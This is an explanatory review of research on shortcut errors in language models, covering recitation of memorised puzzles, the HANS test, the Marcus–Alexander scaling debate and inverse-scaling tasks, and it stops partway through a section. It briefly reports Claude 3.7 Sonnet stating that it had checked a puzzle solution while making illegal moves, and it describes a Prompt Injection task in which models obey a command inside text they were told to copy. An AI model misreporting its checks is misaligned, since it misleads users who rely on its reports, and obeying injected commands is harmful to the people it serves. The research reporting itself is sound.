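# Do Larger Models and Better Training Data Reduce Shortcut Errors in Language Models?

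## What is a shortcut error, and how can a test detect one?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. The strongest models now help to produce new mathematics but still sometimes fail questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this mismatch in *Humanity's First Exam*. Some of these failures happen because the question resembles a familiar one and the model answers the familiar one instead.

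An old river puzzle gives a clear example. A man must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of the three. If he leaves them unattended, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. *Thinking Inside and Outside the Box* (2016) traces the puzzle to eighth-century writings and attributes its difficulty to one step, in which the man has to bring the goat back. A simpler version leaves out the wolf and the cabbage and lets the boat hold both the man and the goat, so the answer is one crossing. Mind Matters (2024), a news site, reported that ChatGPT answered this version by having the man take the goat over, come back, and then ferry a cabbage that the question had never mentioned.

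Others have reported similar results. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a party that weighs 290 kg with its supplies and a boat that carries 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that the total was under the limit, but still answered that the party needed five crossings. In a Global Nerdy blog post, *Goats, cabbages, and wolves*, a later model, ChatGPT 5, gave the river-crossing steps in response to a question about a picnic with a goat, a cabbage and an approaching wolf, although the question mentioned no boat. These anecdotes show that the error occurs, but not how often.

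A **shortcut error** is a wrong answer that a model produces by following a cue that usually goes with the right answer but does not in this case. In the river example, the cue is the combination of goat, boat and far bank. **Recitation** is a shortcut error in which the model gives the memorised answer to a familiar problem when it was asked a different one. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "phantom recall" for this error. Shortcut errors can also occur without a memorised solution. *BRAINTEASER* (2023), an early test built from lateral-thinking puzzles, included the question of which animal has no wings but will fly. Models picked "An eagle", following the association of "wings" and "fly" with birds despite the word "no".

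Many wrong answers have causes other than shortcuts. A model may lack a fact, or it may use the right method and slip somewhere in a long calculation. If each step goes wrong independently with probability *p*, then all *n* steps come out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so with a 1% chance of error at each step, a hundred-step calculation succeeds only about 37% of the time. Malek and colleagues saw this kind of decay when they asked models to count words. GPT-4o's score for counting six different words at once fell from 0.75 to 0.30 when the paragraphs got longer, although the task was no harder to understand. These slips are not always easy to separate from shortcuts, since on long logic formulas the same researchers saw models looking for quick ways to eliminate options. Models can also misread images. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues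 collected from their exam, which mixes pictures with text, so the exam's overall error rate is a poor guide to reasoning about text.

### The HANS test of 2019

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) guarantees the truth of another (the hypothesis). For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" guarantees the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A program can get this right without working out who paid whom, by checking that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The same check gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

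In MNLI, the standard training collection of the time, a hypothesis that used only words from the premise usually followed from it. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 such training pairs in which the hypothesis followed and 261 in which it did not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, which gave the program another easy cue. With these two cues, the program could label most of the pairs correctly without learning anything deeper.

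They therefore built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. In half of them, relying on word overlap, or on one of two narrower versions of it, gives the wrong answer. They tested four models, including BERT, which was then among the best available. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, all four models were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, most scores were under 10%, and BERT got every pair wrong in which the only change was that the subject and object swapped places.

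Those scores are informative because they are far below chance. Random guessing would score 50%, so a model that scores near zero must be consistently following a wrong rule. People did not show this bias. Paid online workers found HANS fairly hard, but they got 75% right when the hypothesis followed and 77% when it did not.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 extra HANS-style pairs, about 8% as many as in the original training set. This eliminated most of the errors, though the models improved unevenly on sentence types left out of the added data. The four systems were small by current standards and each was trained for a single task, so their scores are not evidence of how a 2026 model would perform. Later tests have kept the basic design of using questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

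### How developers train a model, and what "larger" can mean

Developers train a modern model in two broad stages. In **pre-training**, they run it over text from websites, books and computer code, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the word or word-piece that comes next. If a puzzle appears on many web pages, nearly always with the same solution, the model learns to give that solution a high probability when it processes the puzzle. In **post-training**, they train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, typically by showing it good answers and rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly.

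**Test-time reasoning** comes later, when someone uses the model. The model writes out its working before its final answer, using the steps it has already written to predict the next one. As it does so, it can notice that the boat is big enough, or it can simply write out the old solution at length. Studies differ in whether they allow this reasoning, so their scores are not always comparable. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), for example, collected answers from nine recent models without extended reasoning.

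**Model scale** is the size of a model and its training run: the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation used. A model can have few parameters but be trained on a great deal of text. Comparisons of size also depend on which parameters are counted. In the riddle study, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has, according to its name, 397 billion parameters in total but only 17 billion active for any one word-piece, while Llama 3.3 has 70 billion and uses them all. Qwen is therefore the larger model by total parameters but the smaller by active parameters. **Training data quality** is less precisely defined. It covers how accurate, varied, non-repetitive and instructive the text is, and because it has no common unit, each study has to define its own measure.

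Outsiders do not know the size of many leading commercial models. Malek and colleagues name their dependence on closed models as the main limitation of their work, because they could only observe trends and read whatever reasoning the models displayed. Researchers who don't know the models' sizes usually compare product tiers, such as a company's flagship model and its cheaper, faster one, or generations, such as last year's model and this year's.

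Two studies compared models on tests for shortcut errors, but neither isolated the effect of size. Malek and colleagues gave several Google models a set of famous puzzles that they had edited to make the answer obvious. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 17.5% right, Gemini 2.0 Flash 38.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.9%. Greater size is an unlikely explanation for Flash's gain over Gemini 1.5 Pro, because Flash belongs to Google's cheaper tier. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, unlike Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its training data and post-training had also changed. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT did somewhat less badly on HANS than the other three models, but they could not rule out that this was because it had seen far more text.

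To isolate the effect of size, researchers need a **model family**, a set of models of different sizes that one developer built in roughly the same way. If the larger models in a family make fewer shortcut errors on the same questions, size is the most likely reason. Accuracy can also fall as models get larger, which is called **inverse scaling**, or fall at first and then rise again in still larger models, which is called **U-shaped scaling**. Comparing models within a family doesn't isolate size completely, because a larger model trained on the same text also uses more computation, but it removes most of the differences that confound comparisons between model generations.

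### Four ways to test for a shortcut

Researchers can rarely tell from a single wrong answer what caused it, so they vary the question or ask it again and check whether the answer changes when it should.

**Changing a fact that alters the answer.** A **matched pair** is two nearly identical questions whose right answers differ because of one relevant fact. Fascendini and colleagues wrote 30 matched pairs based on popular riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick to find. The nine models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right, which suggests that the altered riddles weren't simply harder. In 90.8% of the models' mistakes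 on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick, which is the kind of error expected from a shortcut.

Matched pairs need careful wording, because an ambiguous question can have a valid answer that the researchers did not intend. Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept one answer per question, but loosened the scoring after finding that some altered riddles had a second defensible answer. Their main result held under both rules. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote a puzzle whenever a model found a valid answer they had not intended. Studies also score pairs differently. Some credit each question separately, while others give credit only when both answers are correct.

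A bigger limitation is that some test sets are built from questions that models have already got wrong. Malek and colleagues told their puzzle writers to check that large models still failed on the edited version and, if not, to try another edit. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Sets made this way are useful for comparing models, but their error rates don't measure how often an ordinary user will run into the problem.

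High scores on the original puzzles may also reflect **contamination**, meaning that the test questions or close copies of them were in the training data. To check for this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is a correlation, but reciting memorized answers would produce this pattern and general ability would not.

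Changing a puzzle's wording while keeping its logic helps distinguish a model that cannot do the reasoning from one misled by familiar text. Malek and colleagues moved 64 of their simplified puzzles to new settings, so that a question about chameleons changing colour became one about football fans changing teams. Every model they tried did better on the rewritten puzzles. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, while OpenAI's o3 gained five percentage points, or about three questions. Some of the improvement is probably an artefact, because they had chosen the simplified originals for being troublesome but kept a rewritten puzzle only if the model that rewrote it could also answer it.

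A model may also change its answer after rewording for reasons other than memorization. *BRAINTEASER* reports many cases in which ChatGPT solved a puzzle in a new setting but failed the original or a paraphrase of it. The original answer was correct for both of those versions, so reciting it would have helped, and the model was sensitive to wording for some other reason.

**Adding an irrelevant detail.** If a sentence has no bearing on a question, adding it should not change the answer. *Adding an Spurious Phrase Makes Models Fail 3x More Often* (2025) describes CatAttack, a collection of such additions, including the statement that cats sleep for most of their lives. The search produced 574 altered prompts that misled the model used to find them, and 114 of the alterations also misled DeepSeek R1, a larger reasoning model. The most effective addition asked whether the answer might be around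 175. A reader could fairly take that as a hint, and a model that follows a hint is making a different mistake from one distracted by a fact about cats. Added text also makes a question longer. When Malek and colleagues put 60 irrelevant sentences into arithmetic word problems, R1's score dropped from 0.75 to 0.50 on a sample of twenty, and they attributed such drops largely to models overlooking the relevant sentences. This test can therefore show that a model is easily disturbed, but often not whether a shortcut was responsible.

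**Repeating a question many times** shows how often a model gets it right. A model normally draws each word-piece at random from the probabilities it has computed, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Fascendini and colleagues asked every model each question ten times, collecting 5,400 answers in all. Kelly and colleagues also vary the wording, grouping their questions into **question families** of four closely related versions. Their scoring over repeated attempts separates models that can never do a task from models that can do it but not dependably. Researchers can also turn the randomness off, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did, but then a question on which the model is close to evenly split shows up as a plain success or a plain failure. Repetition doesn't reveal the cause of an error. If a model recites the long river crossing ten times out of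 ten, researchers need to alter the question to find out why.

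## What did forecasters expect larger models to fix?

Between 2020 and 2022, two writers drew opposite conclusions from the same short lists of easy questions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, took language models' wrong answers as evidence that training on ever more text would not produce understanding. Scott Alexander, a blogger, put the questions to a newer model, found that it avoided most of the errors, and forecast that increasing model size would keep reducing them.

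Marcus began with *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. It continued whatever passage a user started, so Marcus wrote openings that had an obvious continuation. When an opening said that the speaker grew up in Athens and stopped just before naming the language they spoke fluently, GPT-2 added "Greek", and it was also right about Rome and Shanghai. It did worse with less prominent places, giving Creole for Mykonos, English for Hamburg and Spanish for Trenton, New Jersey. For the total number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each, it gave 24. Marcus called its knowledge "superficial and unreliable" and argued for investing in other approaches.

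That May, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published six of its failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. They argued that GPT-3 had the same weaknesses as GPT-2, despite being much larger.

Only some of these failures look like shortcut errors. No obvious cue leads to 24 cookies, for example. The clearest shortcut is in a story where you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis suggested that this phrase, or one like it, often follows such passages. The careless pour and the blocked nose fit a story about poison, and GPT-3 gave that story's ending even though grape juice is harmless.

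They could not check this against GPT-3's training text, but their full set of results supports it. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) also lists the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. With the randomness turned off, the drinker ended up in hospital in GPT-3's completions for those three and died in the one for grape juice. The bleach and grape juice versions are in effect a matched pair, and the drinker came to harm in both when only the bleach should have been harmful.

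### Alexander's re-test

Alexander (June 2022) argued in *My Bet* that criticism of language models follows a repeating cycle. A critic shows that a new model fails at something trivial, a bigger model succeeds at it a year or two later, and the critic moves on to something slightly less trivial. As evidence, he ran Marcus's prompts through the latest version of GPT-3. Of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked.

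Alexander gave the newer version 4.5 out of 6 on the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. It got four clearly right, including the grape juice story, in which the drinker now took a sip to see whether the taste was ruined. He gave half a mark for a story about a lawyer whose suit is stained and who decides to wear a bathing suit to court. The new version's answer was that this was inappropriate but that the lawyer could argue for it.

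The Trenton prompt explains some of the uncertainty in Alexander's marking. The newer model again answered "Spanish", and continued as a proud Latina from New Jersey. Alexander thought this a fair continuation, because Americans who grew up speaking English rarely announce that they are fluent in it. When he asked instead for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English. An unfinished sentence therefore tests both whether the model can work out the answer and whether it treats the sentence as a question.

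Alexander also considered whether OpenAI had patched the published examples. A blog post from that March, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), had relayed a critic's charge that the company was hiring people to write responses. Alexander tried a similar prompt of his own alongside each of Marcus's and concluded that OpenAI had not added the answers by hand. His test is reasonable evidence against memorised individual answers, but it does not rule out training on many questions of the same kind, and he did not publish the extra prompts.

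### Did size make the difference?

Alexander's title credits size, but several things changed between the models he compared.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes | None |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 175 billion | 450 gigabytes | None |
| Updated GPT-3, 2022 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Further training on answers that people wrote or rated highly |

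The newer model tested on the nine GPT-2 prompts had far more parameters and training text than GPT-2, and it also had post-training. Some of the improvement came before post-training. In a 2020 forum thread, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a user put reworded versions of Marcus's questions to the original GPT-3 through a text-adventure game. GPT-3 got most of them right, though it answered that three plates with one cookie each held eight cookies. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2. Size probably contributed, but this comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the extra text.

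The six GPT-3 prompts provide almost no evidence about the effect of size. Alexander called the updated model "bigger" but gave no parameter count, and the difference OpenAI has documented is in post-training. Post-training alone can have a large effect. According to *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*, people rated the output of InstructGPT, a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, above that of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. These ratings show that a model can improve noticeably without getting larger, though they don't measure shortcut errors.

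Alexander also used only prompts that the older model had failed, which made improvement more likely. Suppose a model answers every prompt correctly half the time, at random. It will fail about 50 out of 100 prompts. If someone reruns those 50 on the same model, it will answer about 25 correctly, and those errors will seem fixed even though the model hasn't changed.

The 2020 results suggest that this happened here, because the original GPT-3 had already given a good answer to at least two of the four prompts that Alexander counted as clearly fixed. Marcus and Davis had run most prompts twice, once with randomness and once without. One prompt described a dining table that was too wide for a doorway. GPT-3's answer in the published failure was to saw the door in half, but its answer in the other run was to take the table apart, which they marked as a success. GPT-3 had also given an acceptable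 answer to a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by running 80 of their prompts, including ones that GPT-3 had passed, on the updated version. In 2020 they had marked 45% of answers as successes, 45% as failures and 10% as flawed. In 2022 the figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The new answers were less bizarre and strayed less from the subject, but some had got worse. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit there, two leave and three join, the 2020 model correctly answered seven, while the 2022 model answered five.

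This is a fairer test than Alexander's, but still a weak one. With 80 prompts, the standard error is between five and six percentage points, so a five-point gain could easily be due to chance, and so could the lack of a larger one. Marcus and Davis had also chosen difficult prompts, dropped any that the text-adventure version of GPT-3 answered sensibly, and warned in 2020 against using the set to measure progress. Dropping those prompts should have favoured the newer model, since it removed questions the older one could answer, which makes the small gain more striking.

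### Fixing examples and running out of failures

In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that at least GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right. But he objected that the general problems remained and that new failures were still easy to find. He added that OpenAI kept its training data secret, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it now included his examples. He proposed a bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and it was essentially the same design with more data, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

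Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. His forecast was about particular published errors, while Marcus's was about whether any errors would be left to find. Both forecasts can be right. If a model fails half of all easy questions and its successor fails one in a hundred, the successor will pass nearly everything on an old list of failures, but a critic who tries 300 new easy questions should still expect to find about three failures to publish. Measuring the error rates requires giving both models a set of questions chosen without regard to what any model gets wrong, rather than relying on an old or new list of failures.

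Failures were still common in mid-2022. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) published a further batch of experiments from that May and June. He said he had somewhat selected them for failure, but that they were still most of what he had tried. In one exchange that Marcus reported, Davis asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again and told GPT-3 to think step by step. GPT-3 allowed a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow, and concluded that the cow would be alive again in nine months.

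Alexander answered the proposed bet with five forecasts. The one closest to shortcut errors gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, for example by beating a ten-year-old at such questions. Marcus did not take that bet, objecting in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that "deep learning based" was too vague because it could also describe a hybrid system. He accepted two others, on whether artificial general intelligence would require a fundamentally new approach, and put the chance that it would at 90%. Those two bets could be settled without measuring how often models fail easy questions.

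### Why others expected errors to shrink or persist

Alexander's forecast rested on a trend, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern offered a reason for such a trend in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Gwern argued that neural networks are "lazy": they learn memorised fragments and superficial cues first, because those are easiest to learn. A network can memorise thousands of sums more easily than it can learn to add. With a big enough model and enough varied examples, memorising them all becomes impractical, and a general method of addition predicts the text better. On this view, shortcut errors should decline when model size and the variety of the data grow together. The argument gives less reason to expect progress where the training text contains very few cases in which the shortcut fails, as with a river puzzle that nearly always appears in its standard form.

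Another blogger, nostalgebraist (2021), expected less from scaling. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, he wrote that it mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have, making them more dependable without adding new ones. He also argued, in a point that fits the Trenton example, that larger models get better both at doing a task and at guessing which task the prompt's writer has in mind, and that observers tend to credit the whole gain to ability. If so, fewer errors on Marcus's lists could partly reflect better guesses about what Marcus wanted. nostalgebraist published the post as an unfinished draft and said he no longer endorsed all of it. His prediction that little would come of models' abstract reasoning now looks wrong, since models help to produce new mathematics. But those models also have post-training and test-time reasoning that GPT-3 lacked, so they do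 not show what size alone would have done.

Marcus reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked critics to name tasks that GPT-3 did badly and that GPT-10 would still do badly if developers added no new ideas. Marcus named reading whole novels, watching whole films and answering subtle questions about the characters' motives. These tasks are much harder than counting cookies, so it is unclear from his prediction whether he expected the simple errors to last.

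In a letter on Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders, because he thought huge amounts of training text could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. He added that success would prove little anyway, since a machine can match a human ability by working in a different way. But the error rate still matters to users who want the right answer, whether or not the machine reasons as people do.

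In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala (2025) said that later success on his examples would not change his mind, because he expected developers to be able to fix any of them. It mattered more to him that models with so much training had not already generalised to tasks this simple.

One of Sotala's examples was a sliding puzzle with nine squares, three of them empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly made illegal moves while stating that it had checked its solution. When Sotala first asked how to approach such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm and then wrote code that found a correct 15-move solution. The model had the ability but did not use it unprompted, which is closer to nostalgebraist's account than to a complete lack of understanding. Another example is a plain shortcut, in which Claude followed a stock undercover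 plot instead of the facts of the story. Sotala was planning a story about federal agents investigating a hospital, and Claude suggested that the agents pose as health and safety inspectors, although they had the legal authority to investigate openly.

Sotala is right that success on a publicised example is weak evidence. But if no later success on his examples counts as evidence, they cannot show whether the underlying problem is shrinking. A lower failure rate on questions that developers had not seen would be evidence that it is.

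### How the forecasts turned out

Only one of these bets, about image generation, had a clear winner. A reader called Vitor had argued that image generators could not follow a detailed description without an internal model of the world. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander (2025) recounts betting $100 in June 2022 that a system would correctly draw at least three of five complicated scenes within three years. He claimed victory that September with pictures from Google's Imagen, but an independent evaluation rejected the claim. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney fell short in January 2024, and ChatGPT 4o succeeded in 2025. Alexander won, but he had originally guessed that such problems would go away with "a few months" of research.

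The bet bears only indirectly on text reasoning. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* describes some of the scenes, including a llama with a bell on its tail and an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. The scenes somewhat resemble a shortcut test, because lipstick usually goes with a person, and a system that follows the usual association will paint it on the astronaut. But a picture can also fail because the system draws badly or leaves something out. The bet also compared different companies' products over three years, so it cannot show that size made the difference.

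On text, both men's main claims have largely held up. Newer models handle the 2020 examples, as Alexander expected, and simple questions they get wrong are still easy to find, as Marcus expected. In the 2026 riddle study, recent models answering without extended reasoning did far worse than people on the altered riddles. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists tests that he continued into July 2025, by which time he was giving models high-school and introductory university mathematics problems. That fits Alexander's description of critics moving on to harder tasks, but the riddle results show that critics could still find failures with simple questions.

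Neither man has conceded. Marcus has since said that his 2022 claim was that more training data alone would not solve hallucinations and reasoning, and that this still seems true. That version is difficult to test on commercial models, which differ in more than their training data. According to *Claude vs Monet*, a recent issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, Alexander argues that people who predict an imminent plateau in AI progress are overconfident. His forecast about embarrassing errors runs until 2030. The riddle results don't settle it, because the comparison group was not ten-year-olds and the altered riddles were written to lead models to look for a trick.

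## Do shortcut errors fall as models grow?

Only some shortcut errors fall as models grow. In experiments published between 2022 and 2024, larger models gave the shortcut answer more often than smaller ones on a number of simple tasks, although the very largest models improved again on several of them. Studies from 2026 find that larger models in a family follow some misleading cues less than smaller ones do, but follow at least one cue more.

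### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest that offered cash prizes for tasks that show inverse scaling. Entrants had to submit at least 300 examples, an argument that the task mattered, and a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organisers then tested the entries on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that the entrants could not use, to check whether the trend was a quirk of GPT-3. Reviewers scored each entry on six criteria, including how clear the trend was, how surprising it was and how much harm the failure could do.

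Paid workers also answered at least 50 questions from each winning task, and their answers matched the intended ones at least 98% of the time. Without this check, a task with many mistakes in its answer key could win a prize, because models that gave more correct answers would get lower scores.

Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes. The organisers awarded no first or second prize, partly because many entries did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in real use. The entrants were looking for inverse scaling, so the winning entries show that it exists but not how common it is.

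McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes. One is a strong prior, which leads a model to repeat familiar text instead of following the prompt. Another is imitation of human mistakes in the training text. A third is a **distractor task**, an easier task that the model performs instead of the similar one it was given. The last is worked examples in the prompt that are correct but share a misleading pattern.

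| Task | What the model should do | Shortcut | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation differently | Give the famous ending | Strong prior |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included | Correct the mistake | Strong prior |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | Use the normal meaning | Strong prior |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence that contains a command | Obey the command | Strong prior |
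| Modus Tollens | Accept that "if P then Q" and "not Q" imply "not P" | Reject the argument, as people often do | Unwanted imitation |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Ignore the "not" | Distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Round to decimal places | Distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that would help explain a story | Pick a fact the story already contains | Distractor task |
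| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Continue the pattern | Distractor task |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its outcome | Misleading examples |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a simple equation | Copy the answer to the latest example | Misleading examples |

Memo Trap directly tests recitation. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "heavy" and "fonder" and count the more probable word as its answer, so guessing would score 50%. In most model families, accuracy fell with every increase in size. In the two exceptions, it rose slightly near the top of the size range but still fell overall, from above 50% for the smallest model to below 50% for the largest. GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, did worse than every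 GPT-3 model.

In NeQA, a program inserted "not" into 300 questions from an existing science quiz. One question reads "A beagle is not a type of", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". The smallest models scored close to 50%, apparently because they could not handle the multiple-choice format. Larger models favoured "dog". Many model families fell below 50% once training used more than about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly the amount used to train the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. The small models did not understand "not" any better than the larger ones. They scored higher because they were guessing, which gives the right answer about half the time, while ignoring "not" always gives the wrong one.

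Anthropic also supplied copies of its models saved at 15 points during training, so the researchers could vary the amount of training text while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Accuracy on NeQA fell during training at every model size. On Memo Trap, the smaller models tended to improve with more text, while the large ones improved at first and then got worse. More training text can therefore strengthen a shortcut even in a model of fixed size.

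### Do the largest models recover?

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 prize tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM model, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. Training the largest took about five times as much computation as training any model in the contest. With the same prompts and scoring, six tasks showed U-shaped scaling, with accuracy falling and then rising as the models grew. Four still showed inverse scaling, and accuracy on one rose throughout.

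The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ten of the tasks. It leaves out Prompt Injection, one of the four with inverse scaling, because its score is not a percentage.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Trend | 540B with one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped | 57.8 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped | 98.4 |
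| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse | 69.1 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped | 50.5 |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped | 52.7 |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped | 74.2 |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse | 47.9 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse | 24.4 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped | 84.1 |
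| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Rising | 89.6 |

The term "U-shaped" makes most of these results sound better than they are. On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest model still scored below the smallest. It scored below chance on Memo Trap and NeQA, and well above the smallest model only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect.

The smallest model is also a poor baseline. Google trained it on 40 billion word-pieces and the other three on 780 billion, so the next model up differs in both size and amount of training text. On Modus Tollens the right answer is always "Yes", so a model that always says yes scores 100% without following the argument. Larger size looks more helpful when we compare only the 8-billion and 540-billion models, which had the same amount of text. Accuracy rose on six of the ten tasks, barely moved on one and fell on three (Redefine, Into the Unknown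 and NeQA).

Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can do the distractor task but only large ones can ignore it, though they did not test this explanation.

Changing the prompt made a large difference. When Wei and colleagues put one worked example before each question, the trends on all four tasks that had shown inverse scaling became flat or U-shaped. The largest model's score rose from 44% to 69% on Redefine but fell from 76% to 51% on Modus Tollens. On Pattern Match Suppression, it scored 24% when the example varied between questions but only 0.2% when the example stayed the same. Prompting the model to write out its reasoning as well raised its NeQA score to 89%. Most users ask questions without giving a worked example, so the scores without one are closer to what they would have seen.

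### When shortcut errors replace other errors

A larger model can make more shortcut errors because it understands the question better. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) showed this with cognitive reflection questions, which have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, when is the cave half full? The correct answer is day 59, but the tempting answer is day 30, which comes from halving 60.

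The researchers wrote 150 new questions of this kind, so that models could not have memorised the exact wording, and gave them to ten OpenAI models. They sorted the answers into correct, tempting but wrong, and everything else. In models up to the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fewer than 5% of answers were the tempting wrong one, because most answers made little sense. For example, GPT-1 answered "a lot" when asked about a quantity. The share of tempting wrong answers rose to 21% in the 6.7-billion-parameter version and to between 70% and 90% in the 175-billion-parameter versions. People gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time.

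The smaller models did not have much accuracy to lose. Two of them got 15% of the questions right, but a model can answer nearly all of those by repeating the number that appears most often in the prompt. As size increased, the tempting answer mostly replaced nonsensical answers rather than correct ones.

This pattern did not continue with the ChatGPT models. The last of the GPT-3 models, text-davinci-003, gave the tempting answer to 80% of the questions and the right answer to 5%. ChatGPT-3.5 gave the tempting answer to 15% and got 59% right. ChatGPT-4 never gave the tempting answer and got 96% right, compared with 38% for people.

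Hagendorff and colleagues doubt that size caused this jump, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by further training text-davinci-003 for chat, and the two models are probably about the same size. Writing out the reasoning explains only part of the jump. When the researchers told the models to give the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before and ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right.

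The new models may have seen many similar questions in training. text-davinci-003 went from 2% to 92% on one type of question after two solved examples in the prompt. But practice on one format is less likely to explain the results of the team's second test, which used 50 varied questions with a false assumption hidden in each. One question asked who designed the Sagrada Família but put the church in the wrong city. text-davinci-003 overlooked the false assumption 72% of the time, even though follow-up questions confirmed it knew the relevant fact. ChatGPT-3.5 caught 74% of the false assumptions and ChatGPT-4 caught 88%.

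In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that one type of failure similarly replaced another in 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models. Their questions covered addition, anagrams, the sizes and locations of cities, science, and editing tasks such as extracting the domain from an email address. They classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (not really answering the question).

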